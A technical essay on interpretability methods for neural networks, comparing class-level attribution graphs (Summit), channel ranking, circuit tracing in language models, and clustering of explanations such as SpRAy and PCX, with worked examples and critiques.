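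Summit's use of the maximum probably made the frame detector more prominent. On a grid of 28 × 28 cells, 108 of the 784 cells lie on the border. A channel with a value of 9 in those cells and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 9 and a mean of 1.2. A channel with a value of 4 over half the grid and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 4 and a mean of 2, so ranking by the mean would reverse their order. But it would also lower the rank of a channel that responds to a real object covering the same area as the border, so switching to the mean is not a good solution.

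The exclusion also depends on human judgement. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that Summit cannot automatically measure whether a channel is meaningful, and *influence.py* hard-codes the five channels. Anyone applying the method to another network would have to search for such channels again. The released code includes a notebook that finds the channels used most across all classes, which would be a sensible place to start.

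The network may still use a channel that is left out of the ranking. For example, a later layer might use a frame detector to compute how close another feature is to the edge of the photograph. A class summary can omit the frame detector because that channel is equally strong in all classes, and so can't explain what is particular about tench.

### Frequent and distinguishing neurons

A channel is frequent in a class if it is often among the strongest, and distinguishing if it responds differently to that class than to others. Summit's counts measure frequency. Finding distinguishing channels requires comparing classes, which is easy to do using the columns of the matrix. The counts below are invented and based on 100 photographs per class.

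| Class | Frame channel | Water channel | Hand channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| Lionfish | 94 | 70 | 0 |
| Bus | 96 | 5 | 3 |

The frame channel ranks first in the tench row. If we subtract each channel's average over the other two classes, the frame channel scores 0, the water channel 2.5 and the hand channel 58.5, so the hand channel is the most specific to tench.

Hohman and colleagues made this kind of comparison by eye. After they found the person detectors for tench, they looked at lionfish, venomous fish that people do not normally hold, and found no person detectors in Summit's summary of that class. This supports the idea that the hands are particular to tench rather than something the network detects in every photograph of a fish, although the comparison covers only one other class.

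ChannelExplorer automates the comparison by ordering channels according to the distance between classes. For channel *i*, let $s_{iu}$ be the list of its summary values for the photographs of class *u*. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compute the straight-line (Euclidean) distance *d* between these lists for every pair of classes and add up the results:

$$\zeta_i = \sum_{u<v} d(s_{iu}, s_{iv})$$

A channel with the same value in every photograph scores zero, however high that value is. This helps guard against channels like Summit's frame detector, which Hohman and colleagues had to find and remove themselves. When ChannelExplorer ranked the channels in InceptionV3's mixed10 layer, the bottom two responded to the photograph's border and its bottom left corner, regardless of content. Two channels that responded specifically to tiger sharks ranked at the top.

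ChannelExplorer can also order channels by their variance over all photographs or by the size of their filter weights. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues made the distance between classes the default because, for good models, it produced the most stripes in the last layer. Variance is less suitable for finding channels that distinguish classes, because a channel can also have a high variance by varying a lot within every class.

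However, the distance formula has a similar weakness. It pairs the photographs of the two classes by position, first with first and second with second, although their order is arbitrary. Suppose a channel has the values (6, 6) for two photographs of sharks and (0, 0) for two photographs of cats. The distance is √72, or about 8.5. Another channel has the values (0, 6) for the sharks and (6, 0) for the cats. It does not separate the classes at all, but it has the same distance. If the cat photographs were in the opposite order, that distance would be zero. Comparing the class means would avoid this problem, giving a difference of 6 for the first channel and 0 for the second.

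The sum over all pairs also isn't a score for any particular class. With ten classes, a channel that responds to only one separates 9 pairs, while a channel that responds equally to five separates 25 and gets a higher total if the distances are the same. To explain tench, it would be better to add up only the pairs that include tench.

Any such score also depends on the classes being compared. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues warn that a low-ranked channel may still be useful for classes the user has not loaded. Hohman and colleagues compared Summit's summaries of black bears and brown bears and found that the two classes share many channels in mixed4c. Closer to the output, they found separate channels for black fur, brown fur and the bears' faces, along with others that seemed to respond to bears in general. A general bear channel distinguishes both classes from buses but not from each other.

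A class summary should therefore keep the shared channels, because a reader who asks how the network recognizes a brown bear needs the general bear features as well as the brown fur. A tool could report how often each channel is among the strongest in the class, and how much more often than in a comparison group that the user chooses. Summit's matrices contain the data for both.

Neither number measures whether the channel affects the label. One way to test that is to switch the channel off and measure how much accuracy falls. Hohman and colleagues suggest an experiment that would address part of the question. They noticed that some classes, including zebra and green mamba (a snake), have only a few important channels in the middle layers. They propose taking the channels that respond most to each class, reducing each channel's map to its maximum, and training a new classifier on only these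 values. If it recognized zebras well, the selected channels would contain enough information to tell zebras from other classes, but the original network might still use that information differently.

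## Linking neurons across layers for a class

A ranking like Summit's gives one list of channels per layer, and the lists don't show how the network combines those channels. Suppose that, for tench, the list for mixed4d includes a hand channel and a fish-scale channel, and the list for mixed4e includes a channel that responds to hands holding fish. The later channel might combine the two earlier ones, or it might get most of its input from channels for skin colour and green backgrounds, while the hand and scale channels feed other parts of the network. The lists would be the same in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, a tool has to measure how much each channel contributes to the channels in the next layer.

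### Influence, from the convolution

This is easy in a fully connected layer, where each neuron holds a single number. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 2 adds 6 to the neuron at the other end. In a convolutional layer, the contributions are whole maps. Output channel *j* is a sum with one term for each input channel, and the term $X_i * K_i^{(j)}$, the map of input channel *i* filtered with its slice of filter *j*, is exactly what channel *i* adds before the network removes negative values. It has one value per position, so a tool must summarize it to get one number per connection. Summit takes the largest value as the influence of *i* on *j*:

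$$L_{ij} = \max_{x,y}\,\big(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\big)(x,y)$$

Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum for the same reason as for activations. They mention the sum of all values and the L2 norm as alternatives.

For each photograph and each output channel, Summit records the five input channels with the largest influence. It then counts over the class:

$$I_{cij} = \#\{\text{photographs in class } c \text{ where } i \text{ is among the five strongest influences on } j\}$$

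If the connection from the hand channel to the hands-holding-fish channel has a count of 900 in a class of 1,300 photographs, the hand channel was one of the five strongest inputs in 900 of them. Hohman and colleagues used a fixed number of inputs, instead of the share rule they used for activations, because the influence values followed a power law less often.

As a side effect, every output channel gets five recorded inputs in every photograph, even if it doesn't respond to that photograph. In a class of 1,300 photographs, the counts for the connections into any one channel therefore add up to 6,500. These counts show where the channel's input tends to come from, but not whether the channel matters for the class.

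The maximum also treats each input channel in isolation. In this invented example, three input channels contribute to one output channel at two positions.

| Input channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Influence (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | 4 | |

The sum at position 1 is negative, so the network sets it to zero. The output channel responds only at position 2, and only because of B. Summit would still rank A first and C last, although C keeps the output at zero at position 1. A measure based on the largest contribution can't show that one channel suppresses another.

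Some filters in InceptionV1's modules work in two steps, with an inner layer between one main layer and the next. Summit gives such a connection the smaller of the two steps' counts. For example, if the first step has a count of 80 in 100 photographs and the second has a count of 30, the connection gets 30. This is the highest possible number of photographs in which both steps were strong, and the actual number could be anywhere from 10 to 30.

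Measuring influence also takes more computation than ranking channels. A forward pass normally sums the terms immediately, but Summit needs each one separately. In mixed5b, 384 filters each apply 1 × 1 weights directly to the 832 channels of mixed5a, which makes 319,488 maps per photograph.

### Turning the counts into a graph

Summit treats the counts as a graph. Its vertices are channels, its edges connect channels in neighbouring layers, and each edge's weight is its count. Hohman and colleagues report that the graph for a class typically has a few thousand vertices and a few hundred thousand edges, which is too many to draw, so they select vertices with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages.

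The algorithm can be pictured as an imaginary walker who moves from channel to channel. At most steps, the walker follows an edge from the current channel, and is more likely to choose edges with high weights. Now and then, the walker jumps to a channel anywhere in the network, and is more likely to land on one with a high activation count. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. In symbols,

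$$r_v = (1-\alpha)\,p_v + \alpha \sum_u r_u \,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_k w_{uk}}$$

where $r_v$ is the score of channel *v*, $p_v$ is the probability that a jump ends there, $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from *u* to *v*, and α is the probability of following an edge instead of jumping. A common choice for α is 0.85. The program starts with a guess for all the scores and applies the formula repeatedly. Summit does this 100 times, which takes about 30 seconds per class.

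The jump probabilities come from the activation counts. Summit first divides the counts in each layer by the layer's largest count, so the top channel in every layer starts with a value of 1. Hohman and colleagues do this because the first and last layers have only one neighbouring layer and would otherwise score too low. This suggests that the walker can move along edges in both directions, although they don't say so, because the last layer would tend to accumulate high scores if the walker could only move forward.

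Suppose the graph has only three channels. Across 100 photographs, a hand channel has an activation count of 50 and a water channel 60. Both connect to the third channel, in the next layer, with weights of 80 for the hand channel and 20 for the water channel. With α at 0.85 and undirected edges, the hand channel scores 0.38 and the water channel 0.14. The water channel activates strongly in more photographs, but the hand channel ranks higher because its connection has a larger weight.

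Summit then picks the highest-scoring channels in each layer until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. If all the channels in a layer had equal scores, this would select 40 of the 528 channels in mixed4d and 416 channels across all nine layers. The actual graphs are smaller because a few channels account for much of the total score. The selected channels and the edges between them form what Hohman and colleagues call the class's attribution graph.

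### Tench and lionfish

Hohman and colleagues found no channels for fish or water in the early layers of the tench graph, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appear in mixed4d, the sixth of the nine layers. These respond only to the body of the fish, and the graph has no channels for a fish's eyes, face or fins. One channel responds to hands holding fish, and its inputs in the graph include channels for people, scales and fish.

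They then looked at the channels' dataset examples and found many patches with fingers around a fish, so they checked the photographs labelled tench. Most of these show a person holding the fish. They concluded that the network represents tench by combining people detectors with detectors for scales and brown fish bodies.

The dataset examples support the channels' names, and the training photographs explain why a network would learn to use hands. But neither check shows that this network needs its hand channels to recognize a tench, because a network that ignored hands would have been trained on the same ones. Brendel and Bethge's result is better evidence on that point, although it comes from a different network, because the contribution of each finger patch to the tench score can be computed exactly in BagNet.

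The graph for lionfish, which Hohman and colleagues used for comparison, has no people detectors and few channels for parts of a fish, but many for textures such as stripes and quills. A strongly active channel for orange fish in water appears only in the final layers, and it gets input from the stripe and quill channels. The researchers infer that the network represents a lionfish as a striped body in water with long, thin quills.

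A channel's absence from either graph is weaker evidence than its presence. A channel can be missing because it fell outside the top 7.5% by score, so the network may still use some channels that detect fish eyes to classify tench, or some that detect people to classify lionfish.

### Paths that no photograph took

Summit counts every edge separately, so a path in the graph, such as the one from fingers to held fish to tench, may join edges from different photographs.

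Suppose a class has 100 photographs. In 50 of them, a finger channel *p* feeds a scale channel *r*, which feeds a channel *s* for held fish. In the other 50, a water channel *q* feeds *r*, which feeds a channel *t* for swimming fish. The pooled graph has four edges, p→r, q→r, r→s and r→t, each with a weight of 50. A reader can trace p→r→t, from fingers to a swimming fish, although that path occurred in no photograph. The graph would be the same if each of the four possible paths had occurred in 25 photographs.

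PageRank doesn't correct this, because the walker's next step depends only on its current node. From *r*, the walker is equally likely to go to *s* or *t*, whether it arrived from *p* or *q*.

Summit could count whole paths instead of edges, because it has the missing information while it processes each photograph. The number of paths makes this difficult. If every channel keeps five inputs, one channel in mixed5b has 5⁸ = 390,625 paths back to mixed3a in every photograph. Counting only two-edge paths among the channels in the finished graph would take much less computation and be enough to expose the false path in this example. Another option is to separate the two groups of photographs first and draw a graph for each.

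### Strong connections and the prediction

A path might not affect the label even if every photograph took it. Summit measures how much one channel adds to a channel in the next layer, not how it affects the class score. Despite its name, the attribution graph doesn't show attribution in the usual sense of an estimated contribution to the output. If the network ignored hands when it computed the tench score, the hand channels could still respond strongly to tench photographs, feed later hand channels and so appear in the graph. Only switching them off would show whether they affect the score.

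An earlier tool, AEVis, takes the prediction into account when it selects neurons. Liu, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to explain adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network mislabel them. They argue that strong activations can be misleading. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, for example, the most active neuron detected a ball, and the second most active detected a dog's head.

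AEVis instead looks for a small set of neurons that is enough to preserve the prediction:

$$N^{opt} = \arg\min_{N_s \subseteq N}\; \big(p(x) - p(x; N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|N_s|^2$$

Here, *p(x)* is the network's prediction for image *x*, and *p(x; N<sub>s</sub>)* is the prediction if only the neurons in the set *N<sub>s</sub>* contribute. The last term penalizes large sets, and λ controls the strength of the penalty.

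There are far too many possible sets to search, so Liu and colleagues treat each layer separately and select whole channels. They also let the program select a channel partially, with any value from 0 to 1, which turns the search into a standard optimization problem. They estimate the effect of removing a channel by multiplying its activations by the rate at which the prediction changes with them. The simple attribution method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same approximation, which requires only one backward pass through the network per image.

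For the sheepdog photograph, the five most important channels no longer included the ball detector. Four of them detected features such as a dog's ears and head. The fifth responded to white stripes with dark edges. AEVis had selected this channel from one photograph, but the researchers didn't understand it until they loaded more and noticed that sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark eyes.

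AEVis can also find one set of neurons for several images by adding up the prediction errors across them. For a photograph of a panda's face, the most important channels detected the face and details such as eyes and ears. When the researchers used a group of photographs that also showed whole pandas, the most important channels also included one that detected the black-and-white body.

In one case study, an expert compared 11 panda photographs with 11 altered versions that the network labelled as guenon monkeys. The two groups produced almost identical activations in the early layers, then diverged. In the layer where they diverged, the largest drop was in a channel for black patches that resemble a panda's ears. A panda-face channel in the next layer also responded much less to the altered images. This order suggests that the weaker ear response caused the weaker face response, though the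 expert did not test this by restoring the ear channel's activation.

Hohman and colleagues question whether AEVis's optimization would scale to a dataset like ImageNet, since Liu and colleagues demonstrated it only on single images and small sets. Judging by the formulas, a class of 1,300 photographs seems feasible, because each photograph adds a backward pass but the optimization still has one variable per channel. A more serious problem is that a shared set, like Summit's counts, does not record which channels were needed for each photograph. The panda set, for example, combines the face and body channels.

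AEVis ties its neurons to the prediction, then adds the corresponding connections without measuring them separately. Summit measures the connections but doesn't tie its channels to the prediction.

### Attribution graphs for one prompt

"Attribution graph" now also refers to a method for language models, which predict the next piece of text after a prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They don't use neurons as vertices, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they train a second network to imitate part of the model with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The vertices are the features active on one prompt, the pieces of text in the prompt, and the possible outputs. Extra vertices represent the imitation's errors.

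The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. This is similar to a term in Summit's convolution, but Ameisen and colleagues keep the negative contributions. They set up the calculation so that the edges into a feature add up to its total input. They also follow the paths all the way to the output, and keep only the vertices and edges that most affect it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the vertices while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

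In one example, the prompt gives the name of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote that word's first letter, to the output.

The edges in such a graph all come from the same prompt, so the false path from the pooled example cannot arise. But the graph covers only that prompt, so it doesn't show how the model forms acronyms in general, just as explaining one photograph of a tench doesn't show how a model recognises tench in general. The graph is also hard to read, since even after pruning it often has hundreds of vertices and tens of thousands of edges.

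Later work has mostly made these graphs more widely available or more complete. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces them for popular models with published weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. The original method had treated attention as fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text. It still builds a separate graph for each prompt, from which human experts derive the final circuit.

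### Pooling over many prompts

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Any two features have a fixed "virtual weight", which describes their direct connection regardless of the prompt. But with millions of features, many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together, so their connection never has any effect. To remove these, the researchers multiply the virtual weight *V<sub>st</sub>* by the source's average activation, counting it as zero whenever the target is inactive:

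$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

Suppose two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together. Their expected weight is 0. Another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.5, but both features are active in 40% of cases. If the source activation is 2 in those cases and 0 in the rest, the expected weight is 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so this connection ranks above the first.

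Ameisen and colleagues compare this to averaging attribution graphs over many pieces of text. They warn that filtering by joint activity misses cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together. The average also describes only pairs of features, so a reader could join edges from different prompts into a path that doesn't occur in any single prompt.

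Pooling is also harder in language models because the vertices change from prompt to prompt. Summit counts the same 5,488 channels in every photograph, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

They had more success with narrow sets of prompts. When they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 simple addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for sums ending in 5. This is the closest their work comes to a class-level graph, and it depends on choosing similar prompts.

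*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the changing vertices by grouping features that play similar roles. For each prompt, it compares which parts of the text activate two features and which outputs they promote. It averages this similarity over the prompts where both features appear, then clusters the features. Two features that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. They can still be grouped through other features that resemble both, but the "during" prompts show why the zero score could be a problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also automates the grouping, to reduce manual work.

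Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a counting rule much like Summit's on six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution, then kept the parts selected in at least half the examples. The kept parts typically covered 88.6% of the selection for a single example when the parts were large, such as whole layers of neurons, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

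The large parts were consistent partly because they were important for every task. With the same attribution method, switching off the shared set of large parts for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the sets for other tasks. The shared neurons were much more specific to their task. Summit's frame detector also lacked specificity, ranking high in many classes. Li and Subramani's results don't show how consistent the channels of an image classifier would be, but anyone who pools counts could check by measuring what share of each photograph's selected channels appears in the class summary.

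*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of what averaging can hide. The paper studies circuits, small sets of connections that preserve a model's behaviour on a task. The usual method averages each connection's attribution over all examples and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao applied it to a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score near 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

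| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's examples, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit works for both. Of its connections, 28% belong to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism. A class-level graph could pass the same kind of test and still combine several ways of recognizing the class.

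They found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example by asking about the first or the eighth object in a list, and tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked for another. It did in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

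Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples before averaging. They describe each example by the attribution of every connection, cluster similar examples, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, not as proof of them.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also clusters circuits from individual prompts, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should answer "Mary". In the older model GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two clear groups according to the order of the names. In the newer Gemma, they depend on finer details of the prompt, so grouping by name order would suit only GPT-2 Small.

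## Mixtures hidden inside a class or a neuron

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping similar examples before averaging them in language models, and this also makes sense for photographs. ImageNet's ox class, for example, contains both muskoxen and bulls. Summit's counts could therefore list a channel for long shaggy fur beside one for short smooth coats, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network detects both in every ox.

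Neurons can be mixtures too. A channel that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars may have a high count for a class, but the count doesn't show which of the two the channel detected. Mixed classes and mixed neurons need different methods, because dividing the photographs into groups does not change what a channel responds to, and replacing the channels does not separate muskoxen from bulls.

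### Subgroups within a class

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found the ox subgroups with ChannelExplorer. They loaded photographs of ibexes, bighorn sheep, bison, oxen and, for comparison, cats, and examined InceptionV3's mixed10 layer. The tool draws each photograph as a point and tends to place photographs with similar channel summaries close together. With 20 photographs loaded, apparently per class, the oxen formed two clusters. One contained muskoxen, which have furry, barrel-shaped bodies, and the other contained bulls. The bison also formed two clusters, one of animals in cold surroundings and one of animals in hot surroundings. The other three classes showed no clusters.

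Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues then turned the subgroups into classes. They used the model to sort the ox and bison photographs in the whole dataset, corrected the result by hand, and retrained the network's last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. They report that accuracy and speed stayed the same, and conclude that the method can expand what a model can classify.

Overall accuracy is a weak test of that conclusion. Oxen and bison make up only 100 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Even if the retrained network put every one of them in the wrong subgroup, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on the four subgroups alone would show much more clearly whether the network can tell them apart.

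A cluster can also reveal mislabelled images. When Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat" (a striped domestic cat), they saw two clusters in layers mixed8 to mixed10, one of which consisted of tigers. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, also found tigers in this class using a different method, which suggests that the error is in ImageNet rather than in either tool.

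These three cases look similar in a scatterplot but call for different responses, so someone has to look at the photographs to decide which response fits. The tigers need new labels. The muskoxen could reasonably have their own class, but most people would want bison to stay in one class whatever the weather.

Small samples can easily miss a subgroup. If 5% of a class of 1,300 photographs is mislabelled, 65 photographs have the wrong label, but a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. ChannelExplorer's display would be too crowded to read if it showed the whole class.

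The clusters also come from activations, so they don't show that the network used different features to assign the label. A channel that responds to snow could separate the bison photographs without affecting the bison score.

### Clustering explanations instead of averaging them

We can find different reasons by explaining each photograph separately and then clustering the explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

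SpRAy uses heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a form of attribution. LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here, $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron *j*, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution to *j* from neuron *i* in the layer below. If *j* has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get relevances of 4 and 2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

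The analysis then has these steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with sizes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a graph by linking each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Look for groups of heatmaps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
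5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what they have in common.

The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The matrix *W* contains the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and *D* has each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if four heatmaps have only two links, A to B and C to D, each with strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

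Real groups are seldom completely separate. If we add a weak link of 0.1 between B and C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this jump the eigengap. They use a normalized version of the matrix to compare classes of different sizes.

They tried the method on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

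SpRAy found four strategies behind the Fisher vector classifier's horse predictions. One relied on the horse and its rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. The other two relied on a copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the people who used the dataset had not noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

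However, the network also had a shortcut. One cluster of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image, where the researchers had copied border pixels to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already checked heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, which is good evidence that clustering can find things that inspecting individual explanations misses.

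An average can sometimes reveal a shortcut too. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for horses highlights the bottom left corner, where the tag often appears. This works because the tag stays in roughly the same place. For ships, the neural network relies on the wheelhouse in some photographs and on the sails or bow in others, but the average heatmap highlights only the middle of the image.

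SpRAy also depends on position, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell. This works for tags and padded borders, but the fingers in tench photographs appear in many places. The heatmaps for those photographs might not form a cluster even if the network relied on fingers in all of them.

### From heatmaps to prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues' method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), describes each explanation by its channels instead of its positions. It uses LRP to compute relevance in a chosen layer, then adds up each channel's relevance over all positions to find how much that channel contributed to the class score. A channel that responds to fingers therefore gets the same value wherever the fingers are.

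Each photograph is now a list of numbers, one per channel. For each class *k*, PCX describes how these lists are distributed with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

In this formula, $\nu$ is a photograph's list of relevances and $\lambda_i^k$ is the weight of cluster *i*. The cluster's centre is $\mu_i^k$, and $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how far and in which directions the cluster spreads. Each centre is a prototype, but it may not match any real photograph exactly, so the tool displays the training photograph closest to it.

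Suppose a class contains equal numbers of muskoxen and bulls. Muskoxen typically have a relevance of 8 for a shaggy-fur channel and 1 for a smooth-coat channel, while bulls have 1 and 7. The class average is then (4.5, 4), which describes neither animal. A mixture with two clusters would have centres near (8, 1) and (1, 7). A new photograph with relevances of (7, 2) would belong to the muskox cluster, with slightly less relevance for shaggy fur and slightly more for smooth coat than usual.

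PCX makes the same kind of comparison for real predictions. In one example, water contributed more to a flamingo prediction than it did in the prototype, and red colouring contributed less. The method also calculates how likely the whole list is under the class's mixture, which helps find unusual predictions automatically.

Dreyer and colleagues found several ImageNet prototypes that revealed problems with the data. The tigers were one case. Another was the passenger car class, which refers to railway carriages but had a prototype for buses. For the carton class, the network relied heavily on a Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. The class also included photographs of cats sitting in cartons, and the network treated the cat features in them as evidence for a carton. These photographs got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number of clusters.

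They also tested whether relevance groups photographs better than activation. They took eight related animal classes, fitted one prototype to each, and measured how often a new photograph matched the prototype for its own class. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives these percentages, averaged over several layers of each network.

| Value used for each channel | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
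|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Maximum activation | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| Mean activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |

Summit uses maximum activation, so this result is a reason to doubt that clustering Summit's measurements would work as well as clustering relevances. But the test used whole classes as stand-ins for subgroups. Relevance is calculated for a particular class score, which may itself make photographs of different classes easier to separate. Muskoxen and bulls share the ox score, so relevance might have less of an advantage in separating them.

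Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes were more stable across different parts of the data when calculated from maximum activations than from LRP relevances, especially for VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

### What averages and clusters cost the reader

Averaging produces one summary per class, while clustering produces several, and the reader has to interpret each one. At two minutes per summary, 1,000 classes take about 33 hours with one summary each and about 133 hours with four. The reader also has to work out whether two clusters represent different strategies or just different camera angles.

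Someone must also choose the number of clusters. Dreyer and colleagues assigned photographs more accurately with more prototypes, but the prototypes became less stable. Adding prototypes also did little to help them identify the channels whose removal lowers the class score. They leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

Small classes are a further difficulty. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so fully describing one cluster's spread means estimating 131,328 separate values, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 photographs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable with little data. The method is therefore least able to describe rare subgroups, which are also the ones an average is most likely to hide.

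Clustering can save time if it shows which classes need attention. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 PASCAL VOC classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when a class splits into well-separated groups. Horse came first for the Fisher vector classifier, and aeroplane came third for the neural network. A tool could give every class a single summary and flag classes with low values for closer inspection. It could still miss subgroups too small to affect the eigenvalues.

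### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a class-by-channel matrix, this channel could have high counts for both a cat class and a car class. A reader comparing the two rows might wrongly conclude that the network detects a feature shared by cats and cars.

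Tools that group similar neurons can't solve this, because they can only assign a neuron as a whole. They might put this neuron with the cat detectors or the car detectors, and either group would then contain a neuron that also detects something else.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how looking at a neuron's dataset examples can mislead us about whether it has several meanings. BERT is a language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran sentences from several datasets through the model and collected those that activated each neuron most.

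In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase, or handling one in a similar way. Each list alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are different.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Two annotators looked at each set. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random selections, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

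The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found patterns for 27 of the 33 directions. If an arbitrary combination produces a meaningful list about as often as a neuron does, such a list is weak evidence that the neuron detects what the examples have in common.

They attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences that score highest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. In another dataset, different sentences score highest, so the topic changes. Some of the effect also comes from differences in how readily the annotators saw patterns.

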